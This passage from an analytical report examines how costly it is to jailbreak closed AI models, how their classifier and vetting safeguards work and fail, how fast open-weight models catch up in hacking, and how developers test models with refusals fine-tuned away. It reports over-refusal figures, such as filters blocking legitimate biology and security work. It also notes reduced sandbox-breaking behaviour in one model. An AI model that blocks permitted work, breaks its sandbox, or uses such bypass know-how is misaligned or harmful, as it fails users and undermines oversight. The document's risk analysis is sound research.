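| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

For an attacker who can choose among the four models, the relevant cost is $58, provided that the cheapest model to break is capable enough for their purpose. Some successful jailbreaks also used components that were already public, so finding these jailbreaks didn't take much original research.

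The two strong results are less reassuring than they look. FAR.AI's headline costs are for an attacker who makes little effort, and the researchers held some attacks back. On some models, experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Before GPT-5.6 launched, experts at the British institute also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI fixed the ones it learned of, so this doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result, but it suggests that a skilled team would get further than the software did.

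SecurityWeek reported that outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bug bounty, in which a company pays people to report flaws, and found no universal jailbreak. These hours are not comparable with the institute's 7 hours, because bounty hunters vary in skill and often duplicate one another's work. Still, the model from a year or two earlier that took 10 minutes to jailbreak would probably have failed the same test.

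In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can search for jailbreaks, attackers need fewer hours of expert work, so the dollar cost of an attack may soon be a better measure of a system's defences than expert time.

### The layers around a closed model

Anthropic's current top models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, were released in November 2026. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

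Fable's filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check both requests and answers. When a classifier detects a risky request, a less capable model answers instead. That model is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). So a would-be attacker caught by the classifiers may still get some help, but no more than the weaker model can give.

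The classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as a safety margin. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and if the margin is wide, that behaviour will often be one of the probably harmless ones. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Account bans make failed attempts risky, because someone who needs hundreds of tries has to avoid detection on all of them. They work less well against anyone who can keep opening accounts. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes operations that use thousands of fake accounts to copy the abilities of the company's models. The operators could then release models with those abilities but without adequate safeguards.

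Vetting differs from all of these because it depends on who is asking. To get Mythos, an attacker would have to join a legitimate organisation, impersonate one or steal its access, and cleverly worded requests would not be enough. Anthropic makes one exception, restricting the task instead of the person. Pogorelec notes that enterprise customers outside the cybersecurity programme can use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans code for flaws. None of the jailbreak tests above measured how well vetting keeps the wrong people out.

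### What blocking costs legitimate users

When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic deliberately had it block almost every question about biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives two reasons. The company's tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and building a more precise filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

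It is hard to block only harmful requests because good and bad uses overlap. People who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. A filter can't easily tell them apart from someone growing it to cause harm, especially if that person has learned to describe the work as ordinary research. In August, after rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 passed biology questions to the weaker model about 85% less often. Patients could now ask about their lab results, but the filter still caught virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists couldn't use Fable for their research.

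Security workers had similar trouble. Fable 5.1 interrupted them about 60% less often than Fable 5 had, partly because Anthropic now let it look for software flaws, though not write code to exploit them. The remaining safeguards still measurably reduced performance. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on a coding test, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%.

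In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks had stopped legitimate work without adding any protection. If the two successive 60% cuts in cybersecurity measure the same thing, Fable 5.2 interrupts security work about a sixth as often as Fable 5 did.

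The number of blocks falls when a filter gets better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, but also when a company decides to allow more. Anthropic can easily count blocks, but misuse that gets past the filter is inherently hard to count. A looser filter whose failures had not yet been discovered would produce the same drop.

The safeguards also affect users very unevenly. Early figures reported in SecurityWeek show that at least 95% of sessions with Fable 5 ran without any fallback, so most users would hardly have noticed the safeguards. Those who did notice were disproportionately biologists and security researchers, including many who work on defences against the same threats. They can switch to a less restrictive model, which gives every developer a commercial reason to loosen its filters.

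### Repairing a jailbreak

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government placed export controls on it and on Mythos 5. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored general access to Fable on July 1, less than three weeks after the suspension. The new classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

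The jailbreak seems to have added almost no risk, if Anthropic's tests are correct. The company tested eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot's line of open-weight models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are now drafting a scale that would score a jailbreak's severity on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain.

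The episode shows that a company can switch a closed model off, repair it and switch it back on, which nobody can do to downloaded copies. This affects how long the actor pool stays large. If a jailbreak of a closed model raises the pool from 15 to 90, as in the earlier invented example, and the developer repairs the model after three weeks, the pool falls back towards 15. If a downloaded copy with its safeguards removed causes the same jump, the pool stays at 90.

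If a jailbreak is fixed after three weeks, a novice on a months-long project who needs help at every stage, as failed experiments raise new questions, would lose that help partway through. But the fix doesn't stop someone who got everything they needed before it, and it usually blocks only the jailbreak that was found. After OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, the institute's testers still expected further work to uncover similar ones.

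The more people share a jailbreak, the sooner the developer is likely to hear of it and fix it, so anyone relying on one has a reason to keep it secret. People who share a stripped model lose nothing by it, because their own copies keep working.

A closed service's records can lead to a ban or an investigation even after a successful jailbreak, but the provider does not always hold those records. Some business customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention, and Anthropic is moving them to a system that stores the records on the customers' own cloud infrastructure. Anthropic says it will still be able to detect misuse, but by default the customer will carry out any human review.

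### How long real attackers would keep trying

The testers were doing a job and had no plans to hurt anyone. Most could fail as often as they liked without fear of arrest. A real attacker might be much more or much less patient than a professional tester.

The single-question pilot does not account for persistence. It is also hard to convert an expert's hours into a novice's. A jailbreak that takes a specialist 7 hours might take a novice several weeks, or the novice might never find it, or might get it from a stranger in five minutes. FAR.AI's figure of $14,000 may not be a serious obstacle, since Clymer and colleagues allowed their hypothetical novice almost $30,000. However, the figure assumes that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cautions that the figure measures how hard a jailbreak is to find and is not a market price.

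FAR.AI expects that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others until they give up, get caught or find one whose safeguards they can break. This is plausible, but it is a guess, because none of the tests tracked what attackers do after a refusal. If most would-be attackers lose interest after two or three refusals, even weak safeguards stop a large share of them. But if most keep going, protection depends on the weakest capable model, and defences that take 7 hours to break on other models make little difference.

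Developers could help settle this by counting, in their own logs, how many people stop after a first refusal and how many rephrase the request and try again. But in those logs, someone who gives up looks the same as someone who switches to another company's model or downloads one.

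## Measurements of how far downloadable models trail closed ones

A closed model's safeguards keep an ability scarce only until an open-weight model has it too. The capability lag therefore limits how long defenders have to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that a new model can exploit.

In a hypothetical example, a well-protected closed model gains a new hacking ability in January. Open-weight models lag by six months, so one has the ability by July. If defenders need nine months to prepare, they finish in October, after three months of exposure. With a four-month lag, they would be exposed for five months. In general, the exposure is the defenders' preparation time minus the lag, or zero if the lag is longer. If a new ability appeared every six months and defenders worked on them in parallel, they would be exposed to one of them half the time.

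Defenders can only start preparing once they have access to the closed model or know what it can do. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. But by September the same researchers were reporting that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, was also good at building exploits, so the head start was five months at most. That is not long, because after a flaw is found, someone has to fix it and users have to install the fix.

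### Turning scores into months

Researchers usually compute the lag by finding the first closed model to match an open-weight model's score and counting the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model's lag at release was 64 days, counted from the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to reach its score.

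By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. A lag measured this way drops suddenly when a strong open-weight model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), using 70 short tasks and longer attacks on simulated networks. The short tasks range from ones that a technical person with little security knowledge could do to ones that require an expert. On these tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On the simulated networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months before it, although AISI considers this weaker evidence because there were fewer networks than tasks. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore mostly reflects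 the difference between short tasks and long ones.

Other evaluators combine many benchmarks into a single scale. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses item response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, based on which models solved which tasks. On its scale, a model that is 400 points better has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model has an even chance, the stronger one would succeed ten times out of eleven. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places GLM-5.2 level with closed models from December 2025 in overall ability and from February 2026 in hacking. The research group Epoch AI has one index for general ability and another for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses the cybersecurity index.

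Lyptus Research instead compared models by the length of the hacking tasks they can complete, measured by the time a human needs. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Lyptus put open models 5.7 months behind closed ones. The length of tasks that models could complete had also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could complete tasks about half as long as closed models could.

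| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | Open models as a group | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
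| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's figure for hacking in October is higher than most of AISI's range in July, but the two organisations tested different open-weight models on different tasks, so this doesn't mean that the gap widened over the summer. Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models lag further behind in hacking than in general ability, while CAISI's suggest the opposite.

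Whether a lag appears can depend on the benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8's 90.9%. On a private programming test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Differences are hard to see on a test where every strong model scores above 90%. Developers can also train towards a public test, deliberately or not.

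Hacking benchmarks have the same problem. Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so by that measure it had no lag. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Z.AI had specifically trained the model, through practice, to find vulnerabilities.

Finding a flaw is also easier than exploiting it. About two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, security researchers judged GLM-5.2 to be on par with Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). But on CAISI's test of building exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. Defenders who judge the risk of exploits by the bug-finding result would therefore be far too pessimistic.

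It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months, for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, to 4–7 months. Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose slightly, from around 3 months in October 2025 to 4 months in May 2026. Raschka's figures for the lag at release show no steady trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. A lag of several months fits nearly all of these figures, and defenders would be unwise to plan around a more exact one.

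Developers' choices account for some of the lag. Axios reported that Z.AI delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Moonshot cut hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, so its measured lag of 93 days may understate how far it trails in hacking. Closed developers may also have reached a given score privately, months before releasing a model. Raschka's method leaves out that time, which defenders could use if the developer gave them early access.

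### How large the gap in ability is

A lag of a few months can conceal a big difference in what models can do. In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the British and American institutes tested the model together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) doesn't convert the results into months, but Kimi K3 did far worse than the leading US models:

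| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits for 41 known browser flaws, score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average | 24.4% |
| Simulated attack on a company network, average step reached out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |

The exploit test gives partial credit for progress towards a full exploit. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The leading US models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. But in Raschka's comparison of general ability, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at release, so general scores can be a poor guide to a particular dangerous skill.

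The simulated network had about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. Kimi K3 got about halfway on average but completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two most reliable closed models. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. AISI put the cost of a full-length attempt at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6. If Kimi K3 costs about the same, ten attempts would cost less than $1,000.

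A real attacker would risk more than money on a failed attempt. The simulated network had no defenders responding to the attack, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the target that its designers had deliberately included. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once given that access. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

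The institutes switched off the filters around the US models for the tests of ability, so the scores reflect what those models can do, which is more than a member of the public could get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Someone who can't get past a closed model's filters may get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model.

Benchmarks also limit how much computing a model can use, and attackers can use more. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks of 10.5 hours, up from 3.1, when Lyptus let it use ten million tokens instead of two million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain would take about ten months. If open-weight models benefit as much, an attacker could make up the whole lag by using five times as many tokens on each task. More tokens may not help with longer attacks, though. GLM-5.2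 tended to stall around step 11 of the simulated attack despite a limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. CAISI did not test copies of GLM-5.2 stripped of its safeguards, but refusals may not have mattered much for hacking. The model refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused any of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI used to test the model's safeguards.

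### The Firefox test

In October 2026 Epoch AI published *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), which reported a test in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26. About 200 million people use the browser. If someone using one of those versions had opened a malicious web page, an attacker could have read files on their computer. Each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

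The exploits took advantage of the "patch gap", the time between a developer publishing a security fix and users receiving it. In June, Anthropic had already reported that Mythos Preview, a closed model, built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes. The tests differed too much to compare success rates directly, but an open-weight model was doing similar work within about four months of Anthropic's report.

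The $1,000 figure is the cost of attacking one more version once everything was in place. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. The researchers meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but they spent far more than the novice in Clymer and colleagues' method could, since that novice has less than $30,000. A real attacker might not need all of that research, and a skilled one could share the finished setup with others.

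The same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser, on which Epoch AI also spent about $100,000. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on an unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Firefox's developer, Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder, but they also expect open-weight models to keep improving.

To turn a working exploit into a successful crime, an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page before their browsers updated, avoid being noticed, and find a way to profit from the stolen files or do damage with them. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, uses the Firefox test to argue that several steps have to succeed before an exploit causes harm. He had written earlier that if Mythos had leaked in April, it would have accelerated existing trouble but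 not caused a disaster. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely stood by this but said he was nervous about it.

Lambert is right about the extra steps, but they matter less if many people can already carry them out. Anthropic said that a shortage of expertise had historically limited exploit-building more than any other step. Someone who can run a scam website but could never have written a browser exploit is in A, the group who can act only with AI help. The Firefox test suggests that an open-weight model could soon build the exploit for them. Someone who can do neither gains much less. This doesn't show whether attacks have increased.

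### Models too large to run at home

Most individuals can't run the strongest open-weight models on their own computers. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. CAISI used data-centre chips in the cloud to run a version that stores each parameter in one byte. That version's weights alone take up about 744 gigabytes of memory, and Kimi K3 would need about 2,800 gigabytes at the same precision.

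But an attacker can pay a hosting company instead. GLM-5.2 was among the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that offers more than 400, according to ChinaTechNews.com. Prices are low. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at the simulated network attack would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developer's own rates.

Monitoring by hosts may not be much of an obstacle in practice. Ament and colleagues triggered no safeguards or refusals from any provider they used during the Firefox work, including Z.AI. They had described the task as a security exercise, but a real attacker could say the same, and nothing else about their behaviour would have distinguished them from one. If hosts did screen for this kind of work, the size of the models would become a real protection, because it would push people without their own data centre towards hosts that monitored them.

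That protection would be temporary. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. In the invented example, the hacking ability that appeared in a closed model in January would reach hosted open-weight models in July and home computers by the following January at the latest. Defenders who finished preparing in October would be three months late for attackers willing to use a hosted model, but might be in time for those who would only run it privately.

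### Biology

No one seems to have published an estimate, in months, of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in dangerous biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking results. When CAISI asked models sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more of them than US models did, but CAISI graded only whether it complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct.

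The closest thing to an estimate comes from the non-profit SaferAI, which judged GLM-5.2 to be "only a few months behind" GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks.

Ability in biology is harder to measure than ability in hacking, partly because checking a laboratory plan may take weeks of skilled work with real materials, while a computer can check whether an exploit works by running it. Publishing a test made up of dangerous questions and answers would also be reckless.

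Without a direct measurement, we don't know whether the lag in biology matches the lag in general ability. It could be longer, since filtering training data seems to work better for biology than for hacking, and a developer that filtered carefully could release a strong general model that knew little about pathogens. For textbook knowledge, it could be shorter, because GLM-5.2 came close to closed models on graduate-level science questions.

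Defenders may already have run out of time to prepare for some kinds of help from open-weight models. If these models trail closed ones by a year or less in biology, then by mid-2026 they could give the substantial uplift that Amodei reported for Anthropic's models in mid-2025. Defenders would then have time to prepare only for the help that newer closed models have added since.

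## Developers' worst-case tests before releasing weights

Before publishing a model's weights, some developers try to find out what attackers could do with it. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it published a detailed worst-case test in which it had fine-tuned the model to be harmful.

### The gpt-oss study

Developers had previously estimated the harm from open-weight models by counting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that determined attackers would not use that version. "Uncensored" copies of many open models were already circulating, and many studies had shown that refusals could be disabled. The researchers therefore assumed, correctly, that someone would remove the refusals from gpt-oss.

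OpenAI tracks three kinds of severe risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. The study covered biology and cyberattacks but left out self-improvement, because the model was far from dangerous there and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

The imagined attacker was a skilled team with good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but it could not build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is thousands of times what it cost to remove Llama 2's safeguards in 2023. The test is still relevant to novices because they could use a copy that such a team shared.

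The researchers first made a copy of the model that refused almost nothing. It kept its scores on general tests such as graduate-level science questions, so a competent team can avoid much of the loss of ability found in many models stripped of their safeguards. The researchers then trained one copy further in biology, with access to web search, and another on hacking exercises.

They compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what someone might get by jailbreaking it. The table shows the retrained model's scores on OpenAI's four main biology tests. The expert scores come from that study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

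| Test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about making biological threats | About 20% | Better | Worse | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% (experts' most common answers) | Worse | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Worse | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
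| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Worse | Worse | Clearly better |

On the test in the first row, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained copy outscored the experts. The retraining was necessary because a developer that tested only the released version would have found no danger there.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search.

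Retraining helped much less with hacking. On competition problems for professionals, the retrained model scored 3 points below o3, and its improvement over the original was within the margin of error. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it had hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing its refusals didn't help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon.

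Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional problems with 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not. The result was also soon out of date. About a year later, Epoch AI used the open-weight GLM-5.3 to build working exploits for Firefox.

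### Two questions behind one decision

OpenAI tested whether an attacker could retrain gpt-oss to reach OpenAI's "High" danger threshold. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. The opposite finding would have been a serious obstacle to release, because OpenAI's rules call for safeguards on highly capable models and few safeguards survive the publication of weights.

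OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would go significantly beyond what existing open-weight models could do in biology. It answered no, because on most tests at least one of those models nearly matched the retrained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues wrote, however, that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability. They gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company would be unable to intervene after releasing the weights.

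The two answers can conflict, because a model could fall short of High and still be far more capable than every other open-weight model, or reach High and be no more capable than one people had already downloaded. Both answers were reassuring for gpt-oss, so OpenAI did not have to choose between them. Wallace and colleagues say both findings contributed to the decision to release, which OpenAI made through a "holistic process".

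The researchers had little specialised training data, gave the model only simple tools, and did not restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. A better attacker might therefore get further, which makes the finding on High less certain. But restoring the material might not have helped much. Although OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such cut.

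gpt-oss probably added even less harmful capability than the comparison with other open-weight models suggests. The researchers retrained gpt-oss but not the other models, so the other models' scores understate how dangerous they could be in the worst case.

### What the outside reviewers saw

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked as most urgent. METR published its own account of the review in October 2025.

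METR's reviewers saw an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on a retrained version of o4-mini. They also met OpenAI's researchers. The results in that draft came from o4-mini because OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after hearing the recommendations, which let the reviewers influence those experiments.

OpenAI would consider reviewers' suggestions only if they were relevant to catastrophic risk and it could carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model as a whole or whether OpenAI should release it. It also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published account. METR reports that this did not change its conclusions, though at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between drafts.

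METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. The difference may be one urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly adopted. OpenAI fixed a flawed test that had overstated models' ability, added training data on errors in laboratory protocols, and reported more clearly which failures were refusals.

OpenAI only partly met one request, for clear criteria for calling a model High. The criteria mattered because o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests, so the remaining test, on published protocols, could have decided whether a model counted as High. After METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds set before testing. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered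 them. Outsiders can therefore check much of how OpenAI measured the model's ability, but not how it decided that the ability was low enough.

METR also noted that the study left out attackers who use a model someone else has retrained. A biology start-up with more money than the study's imagined team could retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate research and publish the new weights. A malicious user could then misuse them without needing a large budget.

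### Many small steps

According to Bengio and colleagues, experts broadly agreed by January 2025 that openness should be judged by its marginal risk. The main objection is that small increases can add up, as in the earlier example of five releases. If developers compare each model with the latest ones, the baseline moves with each release, and total risk can rise a long way without anybody approving the overall increase.

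Another invented example shows how much depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose that a test scores dangerous ability from 0 to 100 and that the best open-weight model scores 50. At 70, a model would give novices serious help. Developers follow a rule that a new model may score up to 5 points above the best one available. Five companies then publish models in turn:

| Release | Score | Rise over the best earlier model | Rise over the original 50 |
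|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 58 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 63 | 5 | 13 |
| Fourth | 67 | 4 | 17 |
| Fifth | 71 | 4 | 21 |

Every release passes, but open-weight models end up 21 points more dangerous, rising from 50 to 71. If the baseline had stayed at 50, the same 5-point allowance would have blocked every release after the first. An absolute limit of 70 would have blocked only the fifth.

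The baseline moved in this way during the gpt-oss study. OpenAI first compared its model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out, and OpenAI judged them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. The release looked less risky by the end of testing because other companies had published stronger models. Meta later used gpt-oss-120b as one of three comparison models for a release of its own.

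If every developer published only models no better than the best one already available, the baseline would stay where it was. It rises because developers allow themselves a margin, as OpenAI did when it asked whether gpt-oss "significantly" advanced the frontier, or because some developer ignores the rule. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could reach high or critical levels even if no single release was a clear jump, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

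#### The case for releasing an equal model

Defenders of the marginal-risk standard reply that withholding a model changes little when an equal one is already available, and that it denies researchers and businesses the withheld model's benefits. This is hard to dispute when the two models really are equal.

The reply is weaker when the new model is even slightly better, as every model in the example is. It also fails when a developer merely expects someone else to publish an equal model soon, because every developer in a series could say the same.

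Models with equal scores can also differ in how easy they are to use. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and needs far more hardware. Many more people can run gpt-oss-120b privately, so it could add risk even where Kimi K2 matched its score. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they judged marginal risk by test scores alone and that ease of use might matter too.

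#### Fixed baselines and absolute thresholds

A fixed baseline stops the gradual rise, but it becomes harder to justify over time. Defences improve, so an ability that was dangerous in 2025 may be less dangerous in 2027. Once one company publishes a much stronger model, companies that keep the old baseline give up the benefits of release without preventing much harm.

An absolute threshold ties the decision to the harm itself, but it requires developers to know where serious harm begins and to tell whether a model has reached that point. This is hard to do. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gives the example of Anthropic, which after extensive tests could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

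Developers can use both standards, marginal risk to judge whether withholding one model would help and an absolute threshold to judge whether total risk has become too high. If a new model exceeds the threshold but is no better than its rivals, withholding it may be pointless. Defenders still need to act, because the result means that dangerous help is already available to download.

### What other developers test

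In August 2025, OpenAI published a test of removing its own open-weight model's guardrails. In July 2026, Adam Hadley wrote that he knew of no major open-weight developer that had published such a test.

Hadley's narrower point, that developers should test how well refusals resist removal, still holds for gpt-oss. OpenAI assumed that refusals could be removed and used its own advanced training system to remove them, so its study does not show how little money or skill an outsider would need.

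Other developers have made quite different choices:

| Developer and model | Main test of dangerous ability | Stated case for release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b (2025) | Copies retrained to stop refusing and to become more capable | Below High, and not significantly beyond existing open-weight models |
| Meta, Code World Model (2026) | The model as released | No additional risk beyond existing models |
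| Thinking Machines, Inkling (2026) | The model as released, and copies retrained to stop refusing | No material risk beyond existing open-weight models |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Versions trained with and without hacking material | Does not extend the frontier of hacking ability |
| Z.AI, GLM-5.3 (2026) | Evaluation by vetted security partners before wider access | Safety evaluations and release preparations complete |

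The first four cases rely at least partly on a comparison with other models, so the moving-baseline problem applies to all of them. OpenAI's case also relies on an absolute threshold.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that the company did no harmful fine-tuning because it assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That is a weak reason, since experts share copies of models with the safeguards removed, and anyone can use them. The omission may also have affected the results. In some hacking tests, models described the steps in general terms instead of carrying them out, and Meta thought safety training might be the reason. Meta plans to include harmful fine-tuning in future tests.

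The model was small, with 32 billion parameters, and not especially dangerous compared with its rivals. It solved 10 of 40 hacking competition problems, while the three other models solved between 7 and 11. None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines. Retraining might have raised these scores. Meta's approach would be much riskier with a model near the frontier.

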